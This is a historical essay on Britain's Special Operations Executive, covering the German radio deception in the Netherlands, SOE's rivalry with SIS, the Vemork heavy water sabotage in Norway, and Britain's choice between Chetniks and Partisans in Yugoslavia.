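*Dossier Nordpol* (Wolters, 2003), an Amsterdam doctoral thesis that also examined Britain's internal inquiries, reopened the question of whether the British acted on purpose. According to van Rietschoten, it finds strong indications that they did. It argues, among other things, that the Dutch section took pointless risks, such as telling separate groups of agents to contact one another, and that nobody in London could have foreseen what would happen to the prisoners.

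The risks look strange, but an inexperienced section could have taken them too. A deception would also have lacked a convincing purpose. The Dutch coast was a poor place for an invasion, and the Germans knew it. The Allies had not yet chosen Normandy in 1942, so they had no plan to draw attention away from it. And SOE had no authority to run double agents, which was the job of a committee under MI5, the British security service.

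London's messages are better evidence against the theory. The British repeatedly ordered Jambroes, Beukema and others to return to England, and each order could have ended the German radio game. In September 1943 Bingham sent an agent through France to find out what was happening in the Netherlands, which would have made little sense if he already knew.

SOE received so many warnings that its incompetence still needs explaining. Van der Mandele, a Dutch economist writing in the journal *Intelligence and National Security*, suggests that psychologists would call it tunnel vision, a reluctance to consider alternatives to a preferred belief. SOE had few successes to show its critics before the spring of 1943, and a growing army in the Netherlands seemed to be one of them. This would help explain why officers excused each missing security check separately instead of considering them all together.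 Judd points out that wishful thinking also stopped the Germans from discovering that the British controlled Germany's agents in Britain.

Incompetence and tunnel vision can both explain the failure. The Dutch section's poor procedures let the Germans infiltrate its network, and its wish to believe in the secret army probably let the deception continue after Marks's report. The affair also gave SIS and others material for an official review of SOE's future.

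### The damage to Dutch groups

SOE's own organisation in the Netherlands was almost completely lost, because most of its agents were in German hands. Dutch resistance groups also suffered when they trusted people who seemed to come from London.

The clearest case is that of the National Committee, a group of politicians and businessmen around Koos Vorrink, leader of the Dutch Social Democrats. Late in 1942 an informer, Anton van der Waals, approached Vorrink's circle posing as an agent from England. He carried a photograph of a girl whose father worked in London, which SOE had sent as a means of identification. The politicians asked for confirmation on Radio Oranje, the exile government's radio service. Giskes passed the request to London over a captured radio, and Radio Oranje broadcast the confirmation. Van der Waals then told them, truthfully, that London wanted the committee members'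 names. The police arrested the members on 1 and 2 April 1943, and more than 150 arrests followed from his work among Vorrink's contacts.

The Germans used a similar method against Dienst-Wim, an espionage group founded with help from SOE's Belgian section. Van der Waals gave one of its contacts, an engineer named Juten, a password that the Germans had decoded wrongly. Juten was suspicious and asked for a new sentence on Radio Oranje. London broadcast that one too, on 27 May 1943, and the police then broke up much of the group.

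In France, agents used sentences broadcast by the BBC to prove that they came from London. In the Netherlands this proof was unreliable, because the Germans could also get messages to London through the SOE radio links they controlled. Vorrink's committee had received no weapons from SOE, but its members went to prison because the Germans had taken over SOE's supply line.

Other Dutch losses had different causes. The Germans had dismantled most of the OD before Jambroes arrived with orders to work with it. The National Support Fund, which raised its money inside the country, kept working.

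### Distrust and later supply

The discovery of the game also caused harm, because nobody knew whom to trust. In late November 1943 the Dutch intelligence bureau in London ordered its agents to break off all contact with SOE. Anthonius Wegner, who escaped from Haaren that month, got little help from resisters because London had warned them against his organisation. Frans van Bilsen, who had sheltered Dourlein and Ubbink and taken them over the Belgian border, was falsely suspected of working for the Germans, and a resistance group from Venlo killed him in January 1944.

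The Dutch set up a new office for special operations in March 1944. According to Englandspiel.eu, five agents parachuted in at the end of April with nobody on the ground to meet them. This was safer for the agents, but large deliveries had to wait until they found people they could trust to receive the supplies. The Dutch resistance therefore had to restart its arms supply in the months when deliveries to France were rising fastest.

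The new agents did much better. The new office carried out about 40 per cent of its missions in South Holland, and of the 28 agents who were active there or sent there, five died. But the British army still distrusted the Dutch resistance in the autumn. When the 1st Airborne Division landed at Arnhem in September 1944, it had orders not to work with the resistance, though local people could have provided the information and communications it badly needed.

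### The radio games in France

The Germans ran similar radio deceptions elsewhere, for about six months in Belgium and ten in France, according to TracesOfWar. The most damaging ones in France began in the summer of 1943, when the German security service broke up Prosper, F Section's largest network in the north. Van Rietschoten reports that the Englandspiel helped the Germans infiltrate Prosper, through an informer who went to Paris posing as a captured Dutch agent. Prosper had other weaknesses, including an air operations officer who gave the Germans information.

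Gilbert Norman, a wireless operator, was one of the men they caught. A message sent in his name on 29 June lacked his secret check, and London scolded him for forgetting it, much as it had reminded Jordaan about his. The Germans also used a captured Canadian operator's set to invent a circuit called Archdeacon. SOE sent it fifteen large drops of arms and six agents, and the Germans captured them all.

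Between October 1943 and May 1944, the Germans captured 19 agents and more than eight million francs through these radio games. They also deported at least 167 French people who had worked with SOE, fewer than half of whom survived. F Section eventually tested the captured radios by asking personal questions, and arranged for an officer in an aircraft to speak to a suspect agent on the ground. The Germans sent a man who spoke imperfect English, and the officer realised at once that he was an impostor.

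The 19 agents were less than 5 per cent of those F Section sent to France. F Section had many other circuits there, and RF Section had its own links. The Germans controlled only some of the radios in France, but from May 1942 they controlled every SOE radio in the Netherlands.

SOE could also send people to France and bring them back. In July 1943 F Section's second-in-command, Nicolas Bodington, went to Paris to find out what had happened to Prosper. He returned to London in August, too reassured because he had met agents who were still free. Small aircraft could not land secretly in the Netherlands, which was flat, crowded and well defended, and German troops guarded the coast. None of the men SOE had sent for the Plan for Holland returned to London until Dourlein and Ubbink escaped from prison.

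## Britain's intelligence service against its sabotage service

The Secret Intelligence Service (SIS) had its own agents and radios in the Netherlands while the Germans were operating SOE's radios there. The two services had been at odds since 1940. SOE was formed that summer from three offices, including D Section, the sabotage branch of SIS. According to Mackenzie's *History of the Special Operations Executive*, the head of SIS, Stewart Menzies, accepted the change only because he wrongly believed he would keep administrative control of the branch.

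Most of the detailed evidence on the dispute comes from SOE's side. W.J.M. Mackenzie, an Oxford don, wrote his history for the Cabinet Office in the late 1940s, mainly from SOE's papers. Foot also worked from SOE's files, and secrecy limited what he could write about the other services.

### Spies and saboteurs in the same district

An informant who counted ships in a harbour was useful only while nobody suspected him. He had to keep his job, live at home and send reports for months or years. If saboteurs blew up a crane on the quay, the police would search houses and question strangers, and they might catch him by accident. Woodward (2025), in *‘Amateur, dangerous and bogus’*, quotes a passage from the published edition of Mackenzie's history that describes SOE's task as "to raise mayhem, bound to attract hostile police in droves".

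SIS could also argue that the enemy might repair a crane in weeks, while a good network of informants took far longer to replace. SOE's agents also endangered SIS's people. In October 1942 one of them landed among the Germans in the Netherlands, carrying money and identity papers for an SIS wireless operator, whose radio the Germans then captured. Menzies reportedly called SOE "amateur, dangerous and bogus", and the first two words fairly described its Dutch section.

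SOE's best argument was that people in occupied countries would fight whether or not it suited SIS. Britain could influence when they fought and what they attacked only if somebody was in touch with them. In his final volume, which Englandspiel.eu reproduces, Mackenzie cites an official Dutch count of 23,300 people who died as a result of resistance. He regrets that Britain could not tie these sacrifices to an Allied plan sooner, because doing so might have reduced them or achieved more with them. SIS could not have done this through its links with the Dutch resistance, because those links were, in his words, "extremely bad" and SIS had not set them up to organise fighters.

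SIS had the stronger case in 1941 and 1942, when SOE could deliver few weapons and no Allied army was about to land. By the summer of 1944, a report on a German division was more useful if resisters could also block the division's route. But SOE could not have waited until then to start, because its organisers needed months to find reliable people and suitable fields for receiving supplies.

### Radio traffic and recruits

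On 15 September 1940 the two services agreed on terms that favoured SIS. SIS would carry all of SOE's radio traffic and could refuse any of it. SOE had to pass any intelligence it collected to SIS before circulating it, even among its own staff. It could look for new agents, but it needed Menzies's consent to go further. Disputes over projects and transport were to go to "higher authority", and Mackenzie points out that the lowest authority over both services was the chiefs of staff and the Defence Committee of the War Cabinet.

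These rules were sensible for anyone who wanted a single secret service, but unworkable for SOE, which the War Cabinet had told to raise revolts across Europe, because its rival SIS could read and stop its messages. Englandspiel.eu suggests that SIS wanted to keep control of the traffic so that it could oversee everything SOE did.

By the end of 1941 SOE needed far more radio capacity, and its needs differed from those of a spy network. Menzies unexpectedly agreed in March 1942 to give up SOE's traffic. SOE opened its first station that June at Grendon, in Buckinghamshire, with 12 channels. By January 1944 Grendon and the nearby stations at Poundon had 108 channels, including 36 at a station that the Americans had built and largely staffed. At the peak nearly 5,000 people worked on SOE's signals around the world, more than a third of its personnel. It is very unlikely that SIS would have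 built such a large system for a competitor.

Mackenzie blames some of SOE's early troubles on the lack of a radio expert who could give its problems his full attention. In those years an agent transmitted at regular hours, so the Germans could hear him once and know when to listen again. SOE brought in its first variable timetables in August 1943. A version from a year later did not repeat for four months. SIS's earlier control of SOE's signals can explain only part of the delay, since by August 1943 SOE had been running them itself for fourteen months.

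Running its own stations did not guarantee SOE good service either. Agents in western Europe almost never complained about delays at the stations in England, but in the spring of 1943 SOE's Cairo station fell so far behind that ordinary messages from the Balkans waited up to three and a half days. A reply took at least twice as long.

SIS and SOE also competed for recruits. Foreigners who reached Britain normally went to an interrogation centre in Wandsworth, in south London, where SIS could approach French arrivals before they joined de Gaulle. His intelligence service, the BCRA, resented this. SOE needed recruits from among the same foreigners, since only 480 of the roughly 6,800 students at its schools in England were British. It is unclear how many agents SOE lost to SIS, but its training capacity was also limited. Even at its busiest, its wireless school in England produced only 16 to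 18 operators a month for the field, and Mackenzie says the shortage often held back work in western Europe.

### Aircraft and boats

The two Special Duties squadrons, 138 and 161, flew for both services, and both parachuted agents and supplies. The division of work was informal, but 138 Squadron dropped mostly for SOE, and SIS and the BCRA supplied most of the passengers for 161 Squadron's landings in France. The first pick-up, in October 1940, was for an SIS agent, and an SIS officer later helped train the people who chose the landing fields and laid out the lights.

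This division suited both services' needs. Spies collected maps, plans and long reports that an operator could not safely send in Morse, so SIS wanted small aircraft that could bring papers and people back. SOE wanted bombers that could drop tons of weapons. The small Lysander had room for a few passengers and little else, so the resistance lost hardly any arms when SIS used it.

SIS also received little of the dropped cargo, at least in the one case with good figures. Between September 1944 and April 1945, aircraft dropped 4,634 containers to the Netherlands for SOE and 137 for SIS, about 3 per cent of the total. SIS may have had a larger share in 1942, when there were far fewer flights, but a spy network needed radios, money and papers more than Sten guns.

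With a larger share of the seats on these landings, SOE could have brought more organisers back to Britain to rest, report and answer questions about their circuits. But the landings that carried BCRA passengers also helped the resistance, because they brought the leaders of rival French movements to London to settle their differences with de Gaulle and then took them back to France.

The dispute over boats was more one-sided. Woodward recounts that SIS barred SOE from sea operations in the Bay of Biscay to keep them from interfering with its own. SIS's concern was reasonable, because one noisy landing could have brought patrols to a beach that its agents were using. The ban probably hurt SOE most in 1941 and 1942, when flights delivered less than 25 tons of stores to all of France. A fishing boat could carry several tons in one trip, but moving them off a guarded beach before daylight would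 have been much harder. SOE therefore probably lost a useful route for agents and small cargoes rather than the means to arm a large force.

### The review of 1943–1944

The most serious threat to SOE's existence began in the Middle East. In September 1943 the Foreign Office and the region's military commanders agreed that SOE should stop directing its own operations there. SOE's leaders expected to lose control of operations elsewhere too if they gave way. Sir Charles Hambro, who had run the service since 1942, resigned that month, and Gubbins replaced him.

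In London this quarrel became mixed up with Bomber Command's demand for aircraft to attack Berlin. Then the Dutch disaster came to light. According to the National Archives' *Special Operations Executive and SO 2 (Special Operations Executive)* (1943), the Joint Intelligence Sub-Committee, on which SIS sat, produced a report on SOE in Europe dated 22 December. Diplomats, generals, airmen and intelligence officers now opposed SOE for different reasons. The diplomats, for instance, disliked its meddling in foreign politics, while Bomber Command wanted its aircraft.

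Mackenzie calls the evidence from the Netherlands "irrelevant but shocking". It was shocking, but it was also relevant to whether SOE could protect its radios and whether its reports of secret armies were true. It was a good reason to replace the people running the Dutch section and to check other countries for the same weakness, but a much weaker reason to put the Foreign Office in charge of arming the French.

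SOE's flights to the Netherlands remained suspended until March 1944. They were allowed to resume only if agents dropped blind, so that no German reception committee could meet them. SOE also appointed a new director for the Low Countries in January and replaced Bingham, the head of the Dutch section, in February.

The wider dispute ended in January 1944 with SOE still independent. Mackenzie credits the determination of its minister, Lord Selborne, and Churchill's goodwill. It would also have been absurd to dismantle the service preparing French sabotage when the invasion of France was approaching. Above all, SOE's critics had no workable replacement. SOE dealt every day with exiled governments, agents, air forces and army staffs, and neither the Foreign Office nor the War Office could have taken over this work without becoming a very different department.

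That protection ended with the war. In 1945 SIS and the Foreign Office wanted SOE closed, and it shut down at the end of the year. SIS then recruited some of SOE's training and research staff and, by a count Woodward cites, about 280 of its agents.

### What the rivalry cost the resistance

Rivalry probably did the most harm before the summer of 1942, while SIS still controlled SOE's signals and could block its recruits. SOE was trying to set up its first circuits then, so each lost operator or delayed message mattered. But better relations with SIS would not have let SOE arm many more people, because it had so few aircraft. Bomber Command's refusal to lend bombers limited the supply of weapons much more than the rivalry did.

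SIS or another rival British secret service still opposed SOE after the review. In February 1944 it used the report attributed to Colonel Dewavrin to argue for fewer SOE flights. It failed, and flights to France increased sharply that spring.

The Dutch resistance fared much worse, though rivalry in London was not the main reason. After the flights resumed, the Germans shot down three of the first nine aircraft. According to one return that Mackenzie quotes, SOE had delivered only 73 Stens and 35 rifles by the end of August 1944. The Germans had collected far more weapons than that during their deception. France still had priority for aircraft, and SOE was rebuilding a network that the Germans had controlled for more than a year. Deliveries grew once the Allied armies reached the Dutch border, and by mid-March 1945 SOE had sent 14,344 Stens.

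### Whether two services limited the damage

SIS had its own agents in the Netherlands, so the Germans' control of SOE's radios did not cut every link with London. The remaining links were poor, but London could still use them to hear from people outside the resistance army that SOE wrongly believed it had.

They could also have helped London check whether that army existed. A May 1943 memo from SOE's files, quoted by The Independent, described a sabotage organisation of five groups, 62 cells and some 420 men, all "well equipped with stores". An independent agent who asked discreetly about a few of those cells might have shown that the whole story was false.

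SIS gave SOE two warnings, one about Lauwers's missing security check and one about the eight captured agents. SOE explained away the first and inferred too little from the second. Its officers may have found it easier to dismiss bad news from a service that wanted them to fail, although their attachment to the Dutch plan would be enough to explain the mistake.

Bad relations also made it harder for SOE to get expert advice. Leo Marks, the SOE codes officer who suspected the Dutch messages, waited a long time for an appointment with John Tiltman, a leading codebreaker at Bletchley Park. According to Englandspiel.eu, which draws on Marks's memoir, advising SOE was awkward for Tiltman because he answered to Menzies.

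The separation was also incomplete where it mattered most. SOE had adopted SIS's code system, so what the Germans learned from captured SIS operators helped them against SOE. The papers for the SIS operator in October 1942 then spread the damage from SOE back to SIS. Two services could keep a penetration of one from spreading to the other only if they used different codes and couriers and kept their agents from meeting.

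The two services also needed to share warnings at headquarters, but their rivalry discouraged it. Mackenzie wanted networks for intelligence, sabotage and escape to stay separate in the field, while their headquarters worked so closely together that they handled all British agents as a single force. He thought it "intolerable" that competition between British services should endanger agents' lives.

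Late in the war, Britain's intelligence service, SIS, and its sabotage service, SOE, sometimes worked together. From September 1944 they met every day in London with their two Dutch counterparts, and both sent the Dutch resistance orders to sabotage railways in support of the landing at Arnhem. In Burma in 1945, according to SOE in Burma (2020), SOE successfully ran operations that used SIS assets.

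## Norway: the sabotage of the Vemork heavy water plant

From 1942, SOE and SIS both worked against the Vemork plant in Norway, which supplied Germany with heavy water for nuclear research. SIS monitored the plant through Norwegian informants, and SOE trained the men who blew up the equipment. The raid required ten men and two successful flights, so the shortage of aircraft that held back the arming of the French resistance hardly affected it.

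### What heavy water was for

In heavy water, the hydrogen is deuterium, a form of the element with about twice the usual mass. Physicists wanted it as a moderator, a substance that slows the neutrons in a reactor without absorbing too many of them. Uranium atoms release fast neutrons when they split, but slower neutrons are much better at splitting further atoms. The Americans used pure graphite as a moderator. German physicists had tried graphite and rejected it, unaware that impurities had spoiled their tests, so they settled on heavy water.

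A reactor could produce energy and turn uranium into plutonium, which can be used in a bomb. One reactor needed about five tons of heavy water, and making enough plutonium for a weapon would have taken ten tons or more.

A ton of ordinary water contains only about 150 grams of heavy water. Norsk Hydro, a fertiliser company, could extract it because it already split huge amounts of water with electricity to get hydrogen. Ordinary hydrogen comes off slightly faster than deuterium, so deuterium gradually builds up in the remaining water. The historian Ole Kristian Grimnes explains in *The Race for Norwegian Heavy Water, 1940-1945* (Njølstad, Grimnes and colleagues, 1995) that Vemork had the world's largest plant of this kind because it had some of Europe's cheapest hydroelectric power. In 1934 the company began concentrating heavy water in the cellar, mainly for scientific research.

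French agents removed the Vemork plant's whole stock of heavy water, 185 kilograms, just before Germany invaded Norway. The Germans then increased production. The British learned of this partly from Leif Tronstad, a chemist who had helped plan the plant and fled to Britain in 1941. According to the Nuclear Museum, the British thought his knowledge too valuable to risk sending him into the field, so he trained the saboteurs instead.

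In the spring of 1942 British intelligence knew little about German nuclear research except that it was continuing. Producing heavy water was the only part of that work the Allies could both monitor and attack.

### The advance party and the gliders

SOE chose its men from Norwegian Independent Company 1, known as Kompani Linge after one of its first commanders. They were Norwegians who had escaped to Britain, and they trained in guerrilla warfare and mountain survival in the Cairngorms (Forestry and Land Scotland, *Kompani Linge*).

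Four Norwegians parachuted onto the Hardanger Plateau, the high country above Vemork, on 18 October 1942. Jens-Anton Poulsson led the party and Knut Haugland operated the radio. Claus Helberg recalls in *The Vemork Action* that only Poulsson knew why they had come. The other three, Helberg included, expected to train the local resistance.

The aircrew dropped the men in the wrong place. On good snow an experienced skier could have reached the target area in a day or so, but they took more than two weeks. Each man could carry only half his share of the equipment at a time, so he had to go back over every stretch to fetch the rest. Because of a faulty battery, they reached England by radio only once on the way. Torstein Skinnarland, who looked after a nearby dam, found them a new battery and some food.

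The delay made London suspicious, so it asked the operator a prearranged question about what he had seen early one morning. He gave the agreed answer, "three pink elephants". That same autumn, SOE's Dutch section was still excusing agents who left out their security checks.

The Norwegians were supposed to guide British engineers to the plant. Desplat (2020), in *Audacious Raids*, says that planners thought the job needed 12 to 15 men and doubled the force in case one glider was lost. On 19 November two Halifax bombers left Scotland, each towing a glider with 15 soldiers and two pilots. The advance party had lit a landing site, which was beside a road because the British had no skis. Their radio beacon picked up the first aircraft, but cloud hid the lights, and its glider crashed on the way back. The second Halifax and its glider also crashed.

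All 34 men in the gliders and the seven crew of the second Halifax died. The Germans executed those who survived the crashes under Hitler's order to kill commandos, which he had issued on the day the advance party landed. They found maps showing that Vemork was the target, and searched every house in nearby Rjukan. They arrested Torstein Skinnarland because they could not find his brother Einar, an SOE agent who had been reporting on the area since the spring.

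The four Norwegians moved to an unmapped hunting cabin and stayed for three months. For two weeks they lived on oats, a little margarine and sugar, and moss they dug from under the snow. At one point everyone but Poulsson was ill in bed. He shot a reindeer on Christmas Eve, and after that they ate almost nothing else, including the stomach contents, which prevented scurvy. They had to carry the radio battery down from the mountains to recharge it. They reported by radio that the Germans had doubled the guards at Vemork, laid mines and put up floodlights.

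### The demolition of February 1943

SOE sent six more men from Kompani Linge, led by Joachim Rønneberg. He had two weeks to prepare them for the December moon, and a London bedding maker sewed sleeping bags to his design for 30 degrees of frost. They practised placing explosives on models of the equipment. Bad weather kept them in Britain in December, and in January their aircraft failed to find the advance party. They jumped on the night of 16 February, again in the wrong place, and a storm delayed them for days before they met the advance party on the 23rd. Haugland then went into hiding with the radio, leaving nine men for the attack.

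The plant stood above a deep gorge, and the Germans guarded the only bridge. Local guides suggested mingling with the night shift and killing the sentries. Rønneberg rejected this because he expected the Germans to shoot the Norwegian workers who had witnessed it. Local people said nobody could cross the gorge, but a photograph seemed to show a place where the sides were less steep. Helberg went to look in daylight and found a way down to the river and up the other side.

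The men crossed after dark on 27 February. They waited half an hour after the guard changed at midnight, then cut through the fence. One group covered the German barracks while Rønneberg and another man crawled into the cellar through a cable tunnel. They fixed the charges to the 18 cells where the last stage of concentration took place. A Norwegian workman on duty did not interfere, but he asked them to find his glasses before they lit the fuses. Rønneberg used 30-second fuses instead of two-minute ones to be sure of hearing the explosion.

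One German came out with a torch, looked around and went back inside. The saboteurs left a British sub-machine gun behind and escaped without firing a shot. Five of them skied to Sweden in uniform, reaching the border 18 days after the explosion. The others stayed in Norway or travelled separately.

The explosion destroyed about 500 kilograms of heavy water. The Germans had already shipped some out, so Desplat must be wrong to describe this as everything the plant had produced under German supervision. The first estimate was that the plant would be out of action for eight to twelve months. According to Grimnes, the Germans repaired the equipment in two months or less, but production stopped for five, probably because the concentration of heavy water had to build up again in the new cells.

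### The bombing and the ferry

After production resumed that summer, SOE judged a second raid too risky because the Germans had strengthened the guard. Bombing also looked unpromising because, according to HistoryNet, the heavy water cells were in the cellar of a seven-storey concrete building between steep hills. Bombs could also easily hit Rjukan, which HistoryNet gives as one reason SOE had preferred sabotage.

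On 16 November 1943 the Americans attacked Vemork with 173 bombers. They damaged the factory, the power station and the pipelines and killed 21 Norwegians, but hardly touched the heavy water equipment in the cellar. The raid convinced the Germans that more would follow, so they decided to end heavy water production at Vemork and take the remaining stock to Germany.

The stock of heavy water had to cross Lake Tinn on a railway ferry, the *Hydro*. London ordered Knut Haukelid, a member of Rønneberg's party who had stayed in Norway, to stop the shipment. He recruited two local men. The night before the crossing, they boarded the ferry, told a guard they were workers looking for somewhere to sleep, and left about eight kilograms of plastic explosive in the bottom of the hull, with alarm clocks as timers. The ferry sank at 10:30 the next morning, 20 February 1944, in water 430 metres deep. Most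 of the heavy water went down with it, and 18 people died.

| Operation | Attackers | Deaths | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glider raid, 19 November 1942 | 34 men in two gliders | 41 soldiers and airmen | No damage; Germans strengthened the guard |
| Demolition, 28 February 1943 | 9 Norwegians | None | 500 kg destroyed; five months without production |
| Bombing, 16 November 1943 | 173 American bombers | 21 Norwegians | Germans ended production |
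| Ferry, 20 February 1944 | 3 Norwegians | 14 Norwegians, 4 Germans | Most of the last shipment lost |

### Who contributed what

All ten men in the two successful drops were Norwegian. Poulsson and another member of the advance party were born in Rjukan. Norwegians also provided nearly all the information about the plant, from Tronstad's knowledge of its design to workers' reports on the guards. Rønneberg had never seen Vemork, but he could draw its roads and buildings from memory. He doubted that any other group sent into Europe had such good intelligence.

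Britain supplied the training, the models, the ready-made charges, the weapons, the radio and the flights. In Rønneberg's words, the men "were taken care of by the British the whole way". The reason for the attack also came from Britain. A Norwegian engineer could see that the Germans wanted more heavy water, but only people who knew about the Allied bomb project could decide that stopping them was worth so many lives.

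Britain also supplied uniforms, which the men wore so that the Germans would blame Britain rather than the local people. This seems to have worked. General von Falkenhorst, who commanded the German troops in Norway, visited the plant and at once attributed the raid to men from Britain. If a worker at the plant had blown up the cellar instead, his colleagues and family would have been left to face the police.

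The glider operation failed before any of the British soldiers got near the plant, so it does not show whether they could have destroyed it. But escaping would have been very difficult. They had orders to walk to Sweden in groups of two or three, in winter, through a country whose language they probably could not speak. Rønneberg's men needed 18 days on skis and had run out of food by the time they arrived.

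Norwegians might have been able to sabotage the plant without Britain. Workers entered the building every day, and Rønneberg put the charges at only about 4.5 kilograms. An employee with a similar amount of explosive and no fear for his family could probably have wrecked the cells. The difficulty was finding such a person and getting him out afterwards.

The ferry sinking comes closest to a purely local operation. It required no new flight from Britain, two of the three saboteurs were local recruits, and the plan relied on their knowledge of the ferry and its timetable. But SOE had trained the third, Haukelid, and the plastic explosive almost certainly came from British supplies. Haukelid also had an order from London, without which he might not have been willing to sink a ferry carrying Norwegian passengers, or able to persuade others to help.

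Local people could have attacked the heavy water shipment on the ferry with very little help, especially if they had stolen industrial explosives. It was a much easier target than the plant, because nobody searched the ferry for bombs. The saboteurs who attacked the plant in February 1943 had to get past mines, sentries and a gorge, and they depended much more on preparation in Britain.

### The effect on German nuclear research

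German scientists had told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that an atom bomb would take at least three or four years, and he wrote in his memoirs that Germany abandoned the project by the autumn of 1942. The gliders did not take off until November, so the dates do not support the National Archives' advertisement for Desplat's talk, which said the missions "wrecked Nazi plans for an atom bomb". Grimnes concludes that Norwegian heavy water played no part in the German decision. He also doubts that Germany could have built a bomb in time if it had tried, since the United States needed until July 1945 with far greater resources.

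The attacks probably slowed the smaller German project to build a reactor. Jomar Brun, who had run the hydrogen plant at Vemork, calculated that Germany received 2.5 tons of heavy water and might have received twice as much without the attacks. Twice as much would have been about enough for one reactor. German scientists never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, and Grimnes thinks the shortage of heavy water was plausibly one cause, along with the project's low priority and the bombing of German laboratories.

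None of this was clear to the British when they planned the raid. They knew their own scientists were working on a bomb and had to assume the Germans might be doing the same. By the spring of 1943 they had begun to suspect that Germany did not expect to build one during the war, but were unwilling to rely on this. Olav Njølstad, who edited the collection, writes that the sabotage ended Allied fears of a German bomb "for good". This seems too strong, because according to an intelligence analysis from November 1944 that Grimnes quotes, it was still "extremely difficult" to judge the purpose of the German research.

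The raid succeeded as sabotage but had only a limited effect on the war. An outside sponsor can give saboteurs everything they need and still overestimate the importance of the target it chooses.

### The slower arming of Milorg

Milorg, the main military resistance organisation in Norway, began to unite scattered local groups in 1941. It wanted to build an underground army to help the Allies when they arrived. *The special operations executive in Norway 1940-1945* (Herrington, 2004) contrasts this with SOE's interest in immediate sabotage. According to Coldspur's *Airmen Who Died Twice* (2024), the harsh reprisals that followed SOE's raids alarmed Milorg and made it more determined to wait. This was reasonable, because local people such as farmers in Telemark could not ski to Sweden after an attack as Rønneberg's men could.

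Relations later improved, and Herrington calls them constructive. But Norway was a minor part of Allied strategy, and no Allied army was coming to join a Norwegian uprising, so SOE had less reason to deliver weapons there than in France, where it could expect resisters to use them within weeks of the landings.

Fishing boats with Norwegian crews sailed to Norway from the Shetland Islands in an operation known as the Shetland Bus. According to Coffee or Die magazine, David Howarth, one of the British officers who ran it, wrote that a boat's hold could take eight or ten tons of small arms and explosives. But the crews needed the long winter nights to avoid German patrols, and resisters then had to move the cargo inland. Forty-four men died, according to the Historical Association's *How damaging to the Nazis was the Shetland Bus*. The article's claim that the boats tied down almost 300,000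 German troops in Norway is hard to believe, since Hitler kept a large garrison there mainly because he feared an invasion.

Airdrops increased late in the war. American supply flights to Norway began in earnest only on 31 December 1944. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* records just 41 completed sorties to Norway and Denmark together by 5 March 1945. By then France had received all of its airdropped arms.

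British aircraft delivered more supplies to the local resistance army than to the sabotage teams. In October 1944 Tronstad, Poulsson, Helberg and six others parachuted back into the country above Vemork to arm and train Milorg in Upper Telemark. That winter they received more than 100 drops of guns, ammunition, food, uniforms and radios. The advance party of 1942 had landed with 12 containers. Twelve containers packed with SOE's standard Load A would have held 74 firearms, so a local army needed dozens of flights, while a sabotage team needed one or two.

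This time the aim was to protect industry, because the Allies feared that the Germans would destroy Telemark's factories and power stations before they left. Only a large number of armed local people could guard so many sites. In March 1945 a Norwegian traitor shot and killed Tronstad and Gunnar Syverstad, a former laboratory assistant at Vemork who had helped the saboteurs.

Milorg also needed radios and trained leaders. By 1945, 64 wireless operators were working across Norway, according to the website Operation Musketoon. Herrington's *Special Operations in Norway* counts more than 500 agents sent into the country by SOE during the war. In September 1944, after meetings in London, Milorg's leaders issued plans for several ways the occupation might end, according to WWII Norge's *September 1944*.

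Norwegians had another base in neutral Sweden. From the autumn of 1943 their exiled government trained volunteers there as "reserve police", in camps disguised as health farms. *Norway in exile*, from the Norwegian national archives (Arkivverket), puts their number at 15,000 by the liberation. These men could train openly enough to become a regular force, without needing flights from Britain or risking a German raid.

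When Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945, Milorg's members in Telemark put on uniforms and mobilised in the towns and mountain farms. Milorg had spent four years preparing this army, but the Germans did not resist, so it never had to fight for the factories.

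## Yugoslavia, Greece and France: choosing which faction to arm

SOE could arm Milorg without choosing Norway's next government, because Milorg accepted the king and ministers who had fled to London. Choosing whom to arm was harder in Yugoslavia and Greece, where communists and their opponents expected to fight each other for power once the Germans left, and often started earlier. Either side could use a Bren gun against the other as well as against the Germans.

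Recognition mattered as well as weapons, because local people could see whom the Allies favoured when British officers joined a band and containers of supplies followed. Vladimir Dedijer, who kept a diary at the headquarters of Yugoslavia's communist Partisans, complained in 1943 about how little the British sent. "We have no particular material advantage from the things they send," he wrote, but he thought them politically useful. Williams (1994) believes both sides understood this, in *The Special Operations Executive and Yugoslavia, 1941-1945*.

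### Chetniks and Partisans

Draža Mihailović, a royalist colonel, led the Chetniks, who were mostly Serbs. He wanted to save his forces for a general rising when the Allies landed, and to avoid German reprisals against civilians until then. Josip Broz, the communist leader known as Tito, led the Partisans, who kept attacking. By the autumn of 1941 the two movements were fighting each other.

Britain backed Mihailović but sent him few supplies. Until the spring of 1943, four Liberator bombers in Egypt flew nearly all the supplies for Yugoslavia, according to Ritchie's *Air Power and Special Operations*. A 1943 telegram in the State Department's records put British air deliveries up to then at about ten tons a month. Mihailović's commanders got more from the Italians, who wanted Chetniks to fight the Partisans for them. SOE gave Mihailović gold to buy Italian weapons.

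| Date | British step |
|---|---|
| January 1942 | Backs Mihailović as the exiled government's minister of war |
| 20 March 1943 | Chiefs of staff tell SOE to work with all Yugoslav resistance groups |
| 20–21 April 1943 | First SOE parties parachute in to find the Partisans |
| 28 May 1943 | Captain Bill Deakin's mission reaches Tito |
| 27 June 1943 | London decides to supply both movements if they leave each other alone |
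| 10 December 1943 | Churchill says he wants Mihailović removed by the end of the year |
| January 1944 | Partisans to get 80 per cent of available supplies |
| 1 March 1944 | Order withdrawing British officers reaches Mihailović's headquarters |

### What the intercepts and the officers reported

Churchill's best evidence about Yugoslavia came from German radio messages decrypted at Bletchley Park. *Mihailović or Tito* (Cripps, 2001) shows that he was reading about the revolt there in these messages by September 1941. In January 1943 he received the full German orders for Operation Weiss, a winter offensive against the Partisans. Over the next weeks the decrypts showed the Partisans escaping encirclement, then defeating Chetniks whom the Italians had armed and driven to the battlefield in lorries.

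On 22 June Churchill received a German report on the next offensive, which put the dead at 7,489 Partisans and 583 Germans. The Chetniks had lost 17 dead and nearly 4,000 prisoners. The comparison is a little unfair to the Chetniks, because the Germans had planned to round them up rather than annihilate them, but it left no doubt that the Partisans were doing most of the fighting.

Many of those arguing over policy had never seen the decrypts. SOE's London headquarters received none, and the Foreign Office got only disguised summaries until the autumn of 1943. Both wanted to keep backing Mihailović. Military intelligence, which did see the decrypts, had supported him too, but by late September its Yugoslav specialist was calling the Partisans "the heroes of the hour".

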